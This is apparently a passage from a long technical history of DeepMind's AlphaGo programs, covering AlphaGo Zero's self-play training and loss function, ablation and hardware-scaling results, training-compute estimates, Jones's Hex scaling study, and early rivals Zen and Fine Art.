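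Silver and colleagues call AlphaGo the first program to reach superhuman performance at Go, but they don't say which version did so. Games against people supported the claim well for fast play by 4 January 2017 and for play at normal tournament speeds by 27 May 2017. AlphaGo Lee was probably superhuman, but this was not proven. AlphaGo's formal games against individual professionals ended in May 2017, with 12 wins in 13 games across three versions of the program.

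## How did AlphaGo Zero learn without human games?

Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, had learned mostly from moves its own search chose, but its training began with records of human games. In October 2017 Silver and colleagues at DeepMind removed that first step by starting with a neural network with random weights and letting it play against itself. The resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, was stronger than Master.

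### One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero uses a single network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, whereas AlphaGo Fan used a separate network for each task. Given a position, the network produces 362 probabilities (one for each point on the board and one for passing), together written p, and a value v between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

The network receives 17 grids instead of AlphaGo Fan's 48. Eight show the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, and eight show the opponent's. The network needs this history because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, so the current stones alone do not determine which moves are legal. The last grid gives the colour to play, which matters because White receives the komi. The network gets no precomputed facts about liberties, captures or ladders.

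The network uses a residual design, which had recently improved image recognition. Each block of layers adds its result to its input, so it only has to learn a correction to the earlier layers' output. This makes much deeper networks practical to train. AlphaGo Lee's networks had 12 layers each, while the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero's network has 20 blocks and about 40 layers.

### The training loop

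AlphaGo Zero selects the moves to simulate in almost the same way as AlphaGo Fan did. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, without a rollout. The search stores the move probabilities there and adds v to the record of every position on the path to it.

Three processes run in parallel:

1. **Self-play.** The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. For every position, the program records the share of the simulations that went to each move, together written π. When the game ends, it also records the winner as z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost.
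2. **Training.** The program draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network after each batch, to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
3. **Testing.** After every 1,000 batches, the new version plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. A version that was exactly as strong as the old one would pass this test only about 2% of the time.

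As in Master's training, the loop teaches the network to immediately choose moves that it would otherwise find only by searching. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe the program as becoming its own teacher. The general idea, policy iteration, dates from 1960 and alternates between estimating how good the current way of playing is and using the estimates to improve it.

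AlphaGo Zero's network started with random weights, so its first useful information came from the rules, which determine who has won a finished game. Its value estimates probably became useful first in positions near the end of the game, and then in earlier ones as the search got better at reaching won endings. "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" does not test this explanation, but Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof for UCT also works backwards from the end of the game.

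Self-play can also make a program too narrow, since it may stop trying moves it once rated as bad. AlphaGo Fan's search could draw on the variety of human moves, but AlphaGo Zero needed another source. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it chooses each move with probability equal to that move's share of the search simulations. After that, it always plays the move with the most simulations. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities for the current position, so even a move with a very low probability may get a few simulations. If the move turns out to be bad, the search drops it again.

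Earlier researchers had found that programs learning from self-play could cycle through the same strategies or forget what they had learned. Silver and colleagues saw neither problem in AlphaGo Zero, whose strength rose smoothly throughout training.

### What the network learns from each position

For each position, training tries to reduce one number, the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

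Suppose that the network gave nearly all its probability to three moves early in a game, and that the search then divided its 1,600 simulations like this:

| Move | Network's probability (p) | Simulations | Search's share (π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,120 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 80 | 0.05 |

Suppose also that the network's value was 0.2 and that the player to move went on to lose, so z is −1.

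The first term, (z − v)², is the squared error of the network's prediction of the winner. Here it is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. If the player had won, it would have been 0.64.

The second term, −π·log p, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the search's. It multiplies each move's share of the simulations by the natural logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. For the three moves this comes to 1.10. It would be 0.75, the lowest value possible in this position, if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares exactly. Training therefore raises the probability of B and lowers those of A and C.

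The last term is the sum of the squares of the network's weights, θ, multiplied by a constant c, which DeepMind set to 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which a network can use to memorise individual positions.

AlphaGo Fan's self-play training had made every move in a lost game less probable, including the good ones. AlphaGo Zero would raise B's probability in this example even though the player who chose it lost, because the search preferred B. The loss lowers only the value estimate. If similar positions keep leading to losses, their lower values will steer later searches away from them. The network also learns from each position how all the moves the search considered compare, whereas AlphaGo Fan's network learned from a single move and the result of the game.

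### What DeepMind removed

Besides the human games, hand-made input features, separate networks and rollouts, DeepMind removed several smaller parts. AlphaGo Zero adds each new position to the tree immediately and waits for the network to evaluate it, so it needs neither AlphaGo Fan's delay in adding positions nor its temporary move predictor. It also has no rule against filling in its own eyes, which can kill a safe group. According to Silver and colleagues, all earlier programs had such a rule, and AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid these moves.

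Removing the rollouts was the largest change from earlier programs, since even in AlphaGo Fan they had counted for half of every evaluation. DeepMind could remove them because the new network had become accurate enough to evaluate positions on its own.

### The two runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights.

| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
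| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training batches | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Opponent in the final match | AlphaGo Lee | Master |
| Score | 100–0 | 89–11 |

In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero's rating passed that of AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it won all 100 games of a match against AlphaGo Lee, with two hours for each side as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines. By the method used earlier for Master's 60 wins, a 100–0 score implies a lead of at least 607 Elo points with 95% confidence.

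The larger network from the 40-day run beat Master 89–11 under the same time limits, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, but at 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, playing its 4.9 million games one after another would have taken about twelve years, so DeepMind must have run some 1,500 games at once. In *A big step for AI*, a comment published in *Nature* alongside the paper, Singh (2017) praised the drop from 30 million training games to 4.9 million and from several months to three days. But the 30 million games that trained AlphaGo Fan's value network took one network evaluation per move, whereas AlphaGo Zero's took 1,600, so each of its games required far more computation.

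DeepMind reported no games between AlphaGo Zero and people, so the claim that it was superhuman depends on its wins over Master and AlphaGo Lee. That evidence is strong because Master had beaten professionals 60–0 online. The conclusion would be wrong only if AlphaGo Zero had some weakness against people that Master did not.

### What it learned, and when

Silver and colleagues published games from several stages of the three-day run. After three hours, the program played to capture as many stones as possible, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it could handle life and death and weigh territory against influence, the long-range effect of strong stones. A game from the 70th hour contained several fights and a complicated ko, and White won by half a point.

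AlphaGo Zero also found corner sequences that professionals commonly play, known as joseki, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. After 47 hours of training, for instance, the corner sequence it played most often was a common human one that starts with an invasion at the 3-3 point, but it later preferred a new variation.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in training. People learn them in their first lessons, since the idea is simple and each move forces the next. A program without this concept has to follow the whole sequence, which can run across the entire board, and a mistake anywhere spoils the result. That may explain the delay, though the paper gives no reason.

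Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association, who wrote a companion piece to Singh's, were reassured that AlphaGo Zero's openings and endgames had converged on human ones. This suggested to them that centuries of play had not been "entirely the wrong track". They found some of its middle-game decisions mysterious. Against Master, it seemed to make small gains and losses and still end up slightly ahead.

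### Self-play against human games

To compare self-play with imitation directly, DeepMind trained a network of exactly the same design on the KGS games. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in games that it had not seen, more than any earlier network, including AlphaGo Fan's. The team then tested both kinds of network on professional games from a separate collection:

| Training | Moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
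|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error here is the average squared error divided by four, so a network that rated every game even would have an error of 0.25. The human-trained network had the larger measured error in predicting who won, although a sentence in the paper's main text says its predictions were better.

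With search added, the human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-taught network beat it within 24 hours of training, despite being worse at predicting professionals' moves. Silver and colleagues say this suggests that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. But the gap in prediction is probably due in part to positions where several moves are equally good. A network trained on human games learns which of those moves people prefer, which doesn't help it win.

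Both networks in the test had the same design, so the difference in strength must come from the training. But the human and self-play games differed in more than their origin. The KGS collection has about 29 million positions from amateur games, each recording only the move the player chose. The three-day run produced something like a billion positions, each with the search's evaluation of every move it considered, and the games got stronger as the network improved. The comparison shows that a large and growing supply of searched games is better training data than a fixed archive of amateur ones, but it does not show that starting from human games does harm.

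Master is a better test of that, since it used the same kind of network, learning method and search but started from human games. Silver and Hassabis attribute AlphaGo Zero's greater strength to its no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge". AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master fits that explanation, but Master also kept the rollouts and the hand-made features. The paper does not give the size of Master's network or the length of its training, so the score cannot show which of these differences mattered. DeepMind did not publish a cleaner experiment comparing two otherwise identical 40-day runs, one starting from random weights and the other from human games.

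### What people still supplied

The *Nature* paper describes AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He pointed out that DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search, the rules and the convolutional layers, which recognise the same shape anywhere on the board. The programmers also knew Go well, and Fan Hui was one of the *Nature* paper's seventeen authors.

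Silver and colleagues had themselves listed the knowledge of Go that they built in:

- **The rules.** The search uses them to work out the position after each move, and the program needs them to know which moves are legal and who has won. Training games end after 722 moves at the latest. They are scored by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which can settle any final position automatically, even one that people would consider unfinished.
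- **The shape of the board.** The network's inputs are 19 by 19 grids.
- **The symmetries.** Rotating or reflecting a position does not change who is winning. Training used all eight orientations of each position, and the search showed the network a randomly chosen one.

DeepMind also chose the search settings outside the training loop. It used Bayesian optimisation, which tests a few combinations of settings, builds a statistical model of how they affect the win rate and uses it to pick the next combinations to test. The team tuned the search for the three-day run with a network from a preliminary run, then retuned it for the 40-day run with the network from the three-day run. The 40-day run therefore started from random weights, but its search had been tuned using earlier networks.

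According to DeepMind's *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018), such tuning of the latest AlphaGo version before the match with Lee Sedol raised its win rate from 50% to 66.5% in self-play, a gain of about 120 Elo points. The gain against other opponents was probably smaller.

Marcus's best evidence is an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. It had no built-in rules or tree search, and he argues that it was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero. He suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go, failed and did not report the failure, but he offers no evidence for this. His broader point about search is better supported. AlphaGo Zero's network without search was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker than the full program, which did not learn to search from its games. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on comparing people with programs in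 games, adds that AlphaGo Zero, unlike people, could not learn the rules by itself either.

Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told AFP (2017) that the "clever insights" behind AlphaGo Zero had come from people, not software.

Marcus is right that the program did not start from a blank slate. But apart from the rule that decides who has won, nothing on DeepMind's list of the knowledge it used indicates whether one move is better than another. The program had to learn Go strategy for itself, so "without human knowledge" is a fair description in that narrower sense. Much of the dispute is about whether a built-in search method counts as knowledge of the game.

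### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind published a simpler and more general version, AlphaZero, that could learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, made three changes that affected Go:

- AlphaZero did not use the board's symmetries, because chess and shogi do not have them.
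- It had no test match between versions. The newest network always played the training games.
- It reused AlphaGo Zero's search settings for all three games without tuning them for each, except for the amount of random noise.

After 34 hours of training, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 in a match at one minute a move. It won 31 of its 50 games as White and 29 of its 50 as Black. The overall score corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, and an equally strong player would do at least as well less than 3% of the time.

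The final version of the paper appeared in *Science* a year later with new results. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the same opponent. Each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. Training now took 13 days, although the number of batches was the same.

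| | December 2017 preprint | December 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training time for Go | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Time taken to pass AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| Batches needed to pass AlphaGo Lee | 165,000 | 74,000 |
| Share of games won against three-day AlphaGo Zero | 60% | 61% |

Each batch had 4,096 positions, twice as many as AlphaGo Zero's. The later run needed fewer than half as many batches as the earlier one to pass AlphaGo Lee, but it took more time. The program probably played many more games between batches in the later run, so each batch contained fresher positions. Both runs reached almost the same final strength, and the *Science* paper reports that independent training runs gave similar results.

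Silver, Hubert and colleagues conclude in *Science* that a general method can match one that used the board's symmetries to get eight times as much data from its games. This is true of final strength, but not necessarily of the computation needed to reach it. In the 2017 run, AlphaZero played 21 million training games, over four times as many as the three-day AlphaGo Zero, with 800 simulations a move instead of 1,600. If the games were about equally long, AlphaZero used roughly twice as many simulations in total. The extra games may have made up for the missing symmetries.

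AlphaZero may not have been the strongest Go program that DeepMind had built. In both matches, it played the 20-block AlphaGo Zero from the three-day run. The 40-block version had trained on more than four times as many batches, and DeepMind published no match between it and AlphaZero.

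## How much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware, neural networks and search?

Unlike its strongest rivals, AlphaGo Fan had neural networks and a search designed around them, and it ran on far more hardware. By October 2017 DeepMind had changed all three. Some of DeepMind's tests varied only one at a time, which allows a rough estimate of how many Elo points each was worth.

### Removing parts of AlphaGo Fan

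In 2016 Silver and colleagues tested six cut-down forms of the single-machine version of AlphaGo in the same tournament as Crazy Stone and Zen. Every version had five seconds a move on a machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival, was rated 1,929.

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating | Wins against Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 | 100% |
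| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 | 98% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 | 74% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 | 80% |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 | 36% |
| Yes, without any search | No | No | 1,517 | 8% |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 | 5% |

The versions without a policy network took their move suggestions from AlphaGo Fan's fast pattern-based predictor instead.

The version in the last row is a Monte Carlo program of the kind Coulom and others had been writing for years. It rated 472 points below Crazy Stone, so AlphaGo's conventional parts were weaker than that program's. Adding both networks raised its rating by 1,433 points, putting it 961 points above Crazy Stone.

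Each network's share of the 1,433 points depends on which is added first. The value network adds 620 points to a program that has only rollouts, and the policy network then adds 813. In the other order, the policy network adds 959 points and the value network 474. Each network adds less when the other is already present, probably because both steer the search away from many of the same bad moves. The policy network does this by giving the moves low probabilities, and the value network by rating the resulting positions as poor.

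Rollouts show the opposite pattern, adding 422 points to a program with only a value network but 713 to one with both networks. One possible reason is that AlphaGo's rollouts copied replies from the search tree, and those replies were better when the policy network had guided the search.

Removing the rollouts therefore weakened AlphaGo Fan more than removing the value network did, although specialists saw the value network as the great novelty. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the version without a value network won only 61% of its games against the version without rollouts, while their ratings predicted 80%.

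Silver and colleagues suggest that the value network and rollouts complement each other. The value network estimates who would win a game between strong players, while a rollout gives the exact result of a game between weak ones. Since they make different mistakes, an average of the two is better than either. The value network also ran on GPUs, while the rollouts ran on CPUs. At 3 to 5 milliseconds per position, the six GPUs that DeepMind assigned to the value network could evaluate roughly 6,000 to 10,000 positions in five seconds, while the CPUs could play about 200,000 rollouts. Without rollouts, the CPUs had much less to do.

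The cut-down versions shared most of their design, so games between them could have exaggerated their differences. Results against Crazy Stone, a separate program, suggest that this was not a serious problem. Adding the value network to the rollouts-only version raised its win rate against Crazy Stone from 5% to 80%, which corresponds to a gain of about 750 points, more than the 620 in the ratings.

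Search was also essential. The policy network that imitated people was 1,373 points weaker than the full program on one machine when it chose moves without looking ahead. The 2016 tests do not support a simple division of AlphaGo's strength into shares, because the networks played far worse without search and the search without the networks was weaker than Crazy Stone's.

### Diminishing returns to playing hardware

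In another test, DeepMind varied the hardware and gave each version two seconds a move. Each search thread is one of the simulations that the program runs in parallel.

| GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3,079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3,140 |
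| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3,168 |

The second GPU added 557 points, the next two added 112 and the next four added 40. The version that played Fan Hui used 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs as the single machine, and was 250 points stronger. That is about 56 points for each doubling, close to the 60 points that MoGo gained from its last doubling of simulations years earlier. At that scale, more hardware helped AlphaGo about as much as it had helped the old programs, but the networks had raised its starting level.

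The gains from adding search threads declined more smoothly. On the single machine with all eight GPUs, going from one thread to two added 190 points, and the next four doublings added 171, 101, 113 and 89.

This is partly because a search tree branches. If the policy network leaves about three serious moves in each position, looking one move further ahead takes about three times as many simulations. Each doubling therefore extends the search by less than one move, and each extra move of depth reveals fewer mistakes as the search gets deeper. Parallel simulations also waste some effort, as they did in the older programs.

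Spreading the search over many machines reduces efficiency further, because one master machine holds the whole tree and must exchange positions and results with the others. The version with 64 GPUs won only 52% of its games against the version with eight. The 64-GPU version also ran 12 search threads instead of 40, so the test does not separate the effect of communication from that of using fewer threads.

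The jump from one GPU to two seems too large to come from speed alone, since later doublings added so little. The single GPU had to run both networks, which may have created a bottleneck in the search that a second GPU removed, but DeepMind did not explain the result. The versions in this test also played only each other, so their ratings probably overstate how much the hardware helped against other opponents.

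### Was it only slightly better on equal hardware?

On the eve of the match against Lee Sedol, Brundage wrote that the single-GPU version of AlphaGo was rated only slightly higher than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no higher than Zen19X, the newest version of Zen. He argued that comparing the distributed AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixed up the best that a small team could do with modest computers and the best that a large team could do with enormous ones. He thought AlphaGo probably had some advantage on equal hardware, but a much smaller one than the headline results implied.

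The one-GPU version was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, or about one amateur dan. The true lead may have been smaller, because DeepMind gave the eight-GPU version the same rating of 2,890 at two seconds a move in the hardware test as at five. A program is normally weaker with less time, so the ratings in that test are probably a little high compared with Crazy Stone's.

But the argument depends heavily on one row of the table. With a second GPU, AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 809 points, or about three and a half dan, and two GPUs are not enormous hardware. Brundage thought the best comparison would be with Facebook's darkfmcts3 on equal hardware, which nobody had tested. The available evidence favours AlphaGo. Darkfmcts3 held 5 dan on KGS with 44 GPUs, one rank below Crazy Stone, while AlphaGo with eight GPUs won practically all its games against Crazy Stone. This comparison mixes games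 against people with games between programs, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. Most of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs therefore came from its design and training.

The contributions of hardware and networks are hard to separate. Crazy Stone could not have used GPUs, so AlphaGo's hardware would have helped it only through the extra CPUs. The GPUs were useful because AlphaGo had networks to run on them, and the networks were too slow to be practical without GPUs.

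Brundage also suggested that human players span a fairly narrow part of the possible range of skill, and this point has held up better. His evidence was that hardware alone raised the same program's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, from amateur to professional strength. He argued that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later with the same methods, its program might have jumped from amateur to superhuman play in a single step.

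Brundage also extended the trend to about five minutes a move, closer to the conditions of the match in Seoul, and projected a rating of around 3,500, about Lee Sedol's level. Going from two seconds to five minutes takes a little over seven doublings, so the projection implies a gain of about 50 points per doubling, which fits the last part of DeepMind's table. Brundage warned that returns might fall at higher levels. The match could not test his projection because DeepMind had also retrained the networks.

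### Stronger versions on less hardware

Later versions became much stronger without using more hardware during play. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated the four main versions at five seconds a move:

| Program | Elo rating | Processors for the networks |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
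| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | not given |

GPUs and TPUs are different chips, so the table does not show whether AlphaGo Lee had more or less computing power than AlphaGo Fan. But faster chips cannot explain much of AlphaGo Lee's 595-point gain. At 56 points per doubling of computing power, the gain would have taken ten or eleven doublings, and each TPU would have had to match several thousand GPUs. Most of the gain must have come from larger networks and better training.

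Master used a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee but was rated 1,119 Elo points higher. AlphaGo Zero was rated another 327 points higher on the same hardware as Master. Under the Elo formula, a 327-point lead implies an 87% win rate, which is consistent with Zero's 89–11 win over Master at two hours a side.

Ratings this high should be treated with some caution. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Those matches provided at most 15 games against people. Ratings above AlphaGo Lee's are based on games between programs, most of them related to one another.

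Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network, playing whichever move it rated most probable, was only 89 Elo points weaker than AlphaGo Fan searching with 176 GPUs (last row of the table). AlphaGo Fan's policy network alone was rated 1,517, so play without search had improved by more than 1,500 points in two years.

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network, against about 1,600 for AlphaGo Fan on its full hardware, so it did not become less important as the network improved. AlphaGo Zero's training games used 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. At that speed, five seconds would allow 20,000, which works out at about 150 points for each doubling of simulations, starting from one. The gain from search may have grown because a more accurate network makes each simulation more informative, so the search makes fewer mistakes. Part of the increase may also be an artefact of rating a program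 against its own network.

### Two design changes worth about 600 points each

AlphaGo Zero's network differed from AlphaGo Lee's in using a residual design and in combining the policy and value networks into one. To measure the effect of each change, DeepMind trained networks with all four combinations of the old and new designs on the same data, the last 2 million self-play games of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. It then had the four networks play each other, each using AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds a move.

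The residual design added over 600 points and reduced the errors in predicting moves and winners. The plain network in this comparison had 12 layers and the residual one about 40, so the gain in points includes the effect of greater depth. The deeper network needs about three times as much computation per position, and it won despite examining far fewer positions in the same time.

Combining the two networks added about another 600 points. The combined network predicted professionals' moves slightly less well but predicted winners better. Part of the gain came from speed, since one network can do the work of two. But at 150 points per doubling of simulations, halving the computation for each evaluation would explain only about a quarter of the gain. Silver and colleagues put more weight on the fact that a network trained for both tasks must find features of the position that are useful for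 both, which makes it less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Together the two changes were worth about 1,200 points, close to the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master. The new training method may still have contributed, because gains in this kind of test overlap, as they did in 2016. All four networks also learned from games AlphaGo Zero had already produced. A better design might have been worth less with AlphaGo Lee's older and weaker training games.

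### Training compute rose enormously

Playing compute (the hardware and time a program uses to choose its moves) fell, but training compute rose by a much larger factor. Training compute is measured in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI systems, Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models to take more than 10^23 FLOP to train, over ten times as much as any earlier model.

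A table from Epoch AI has very different figures: 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP for Master and 6.5 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Zero. The published details of the 40-day run suggest why. Its network had about 80 layers, and a single evaluation took about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP. DeepMind used the network for two purposes during training:

- **Playing the training games.** At about 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, 29 million games required about 9 × 10^12 evaluations, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP.
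- **Adjusting the weights.** The program processed 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. Learning from a position costs about as much as three evaluations, so this took 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

The table's figure for AlphaGo Zero almost exactly matches the computation used to adjust the weights, so it probably leaves out the self-play games, which took nearly 500 times as much. Those games have to be included in the computation needed to produce the network, because they were its only source of data. The estimate of 3 × 10^23 is probably somewhat high, since the program resigned lost games early and could reuse parts of its search between moves, but it supports Epoch's statement that the total was above 10^23.

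The same method gives rough totals for two other versions:

| Version | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | about 10^20 | calculated from the 2016 paper |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | about 3 × 10^22 | calculated from the 2017 paper |
| AlphaGo Master | over 10^23 | Epoch AI |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | about 3 × 10^23 | calculated from the 2017 paper |

The figure for AlphaGo Fan could be off by a factor of several, and DeepMind published too little about AlphaGo Lee's training to allow a similar calculation. Even so, training compute grew by a factor of thousands in two years. Most of the increase came from searching at every move of the training games, which AlphaGo Fan had not done in self-play.

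### Why Master and Zero lie off the wider trend

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 important systems since 1952. It dates a new class of very large models to AlphaGo in late 2015, when companies began using 10 to 100 times as much computation as the existing trend implied. Master and AlphaGo Zero used unusually large amounts even for this class. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that took the most computation of any model in 2020, needed only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier.

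Sevilla and colleagues looked separately at the models that had set new records for training compute. Without Master and AlphaGo Zero, record compute doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 onwards, and a straight trend line on a logarithmic scale accounted for 93% of the variation. When the two programs were included, growth looked slower and the trend line accounted for only 66% of the variation.

Epoch AI excludes both programs from its trend for the most compute-intensive models because they were game-playing systems and most of their computation went into simulating games to generate data. Including them makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards, and the best fit becomes a trend with a sudden slowdown around 2018.

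This is a sensible choice for a trend mainly about systems that learn from existing data, such as language models trained on text. A Go program can generate as many training games as its owner will pay for, so its training compute is limited by budget rather than by the supply of data. But the simulated games matter most for explaining AlphaGo's strength.

### Trading training for search

AlphaGo's history suggests that more training can replace search during play, but the effect is hard to separate because DeepMind changed the network design, the training method and the hardware at the same time. Jones (2021) isolated the trade-off between training and search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* by applying AlphaZero's method to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex has simple rules, and its difficulty changes with the size of the board.

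Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had the snapshots play each other. Training them all took about 500 hours on ordinary GPUs. The program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones could fix the top of the rating scale at perfect play, which nobody can do for Go.

Ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, once training had begun to help and until play was perfect. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the games. Strength rose smoothly with training compute, with no sudden jump that might have marked the discovery of an important idea, and the slope was the same on every board size.

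Jones then varied how much networks trained on the 9 by 9 board searched during play, from one position per move to 512. With ten times as much training compute, a network could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until it no longer searched at all.

Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same gain in strength, and suggests an explanation for the surprising result. Search improves play only in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in all the positions that might arise. Training therefore takes far more computation in total, but it is done once and benefits every later game. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run took about as much computation as half a billion five-second moves.

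At the exchange rate found in Hex, Master would have needed about eight times as much training compute as AlphaGo Lee to make up for having a twelfth of its TPUs. Gaining 1,119 Elo points as well would have taken another factor of about 170, or roughly 1,400 times as much in all. If Master used a little over 10^23 FLOP, AlphaGo Lee would then have used about 10^20, no more than the estimate for AlphaGo Fan. But AlphaGo Lee had larger networks than AlphaGo Fan and trained for longer, so it must have used more. Training compute alone therefore does not seem to explain Master's improvement, which fits DeepMind's finding that changes to the network design were worth hundreds of points.

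This calculation assumes that Go behaves like Hex. Jones warned that the smooth relations might be peculiar to Hex, and the networks in the study were tiny compared with AlphaGo's. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, which are also much simpler than Go. The exact exchange rate for Go therefore remains uncertain.

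## How quickly did other groups match AlphaGo?

DeepMind published descriptions of AlphaGo's networks and training but never released the program, its code or its trained networks, so other groups had to build their own versions and could not test them against the original. The best way to judge whether one of these versions had caught up is to compare its results against professionals with AlphaGo's.

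The lag also depends on the starting date. AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui in October 2015, and DeepMind published its method in January 2016. DeepMind took longer to explain AlphaGo Lee and Master, describing how they differed from the first version only in October 2017, in the AlphaGo Zero paper. Until then, other teams had one paper and the records of AlphaGo's games to work from.

### Zen

After AlphaGo, Zen was the next program to play even games against famous professionals. Its developers, Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato, were already adding neural networks in January 2016, and by September an account running the new version held 9 dan, the highest rank on the KGS server. In November Zen played three games against Cho Chikun under the name DeepZenGo. According to Lisy (2016), in *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1*, many people had considered Cho the best player in the world in the 1980s,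 and he was still playing at a top professional level.

The match was played on even terms with a komi of 6.5 under Japanese rules. Each side had two hours, then three 60-second periods, according to the Nihon Ki-in's *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016). Zen led for most of the first game but resigned after move 223. Michael Redmond thought it played the opening and middle game at a professional level and lost in the endgame, as he explained in the American Go E-Journal's *Cho defeats Deep Zen Go; Game 2 Tonight at 11* (2016). In the second game, Cho built many separate groups, as he often did against people, and Zen killed one of them. In the third, Zen made an early mistake, took a risk while still behind in the endgame, and lost.

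Dwango, a Japanese video-sharing company, and the University of Tokyo supported Zen's development. CDRinfo reported that Zen ran on a "dual-core CPU", but this is probably garbled, since such a small machine could hardly have run deep networks fast enough.

In March 2017 Zen played in a tournament against one professional each from South Korea, China and Japan. It lost to Park Junghwan and Mi Yuting and beat Iyama Yuta of Japan, according to the page *World Go Championship 2017*.

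Zen's two wins in six games imply that it was about 120 Elo points weaker than its average opponent. If those opponents averaged around 3,400 on the professional rating list DeepMind used, Zen was at about 3,300, between AlphaGo Fan (3,144) and AlphaGo Lee (3,739). With only six games, this estimate could be off by hundreds of points either way. In the forum thread *Cho Chihoon vs AI(DeepZenGo)*, one member put Zen level with the single-machine version of AlphaGo Fan, though he added that a friend disagreed. Zen seems to have caught up with AlphaGo Fan by November 2016, about thirteen months after the match in London. Six weeks after Cho's win, Master had beaten professionals 60–0.

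### Fine Art

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, built a Go program from scratch that surpassed Zen within a year. Its laboratory began work on the program, Fine Art, after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, according to AI Business (2017). Fine Art first played Ke Jie that November, and each won a game.

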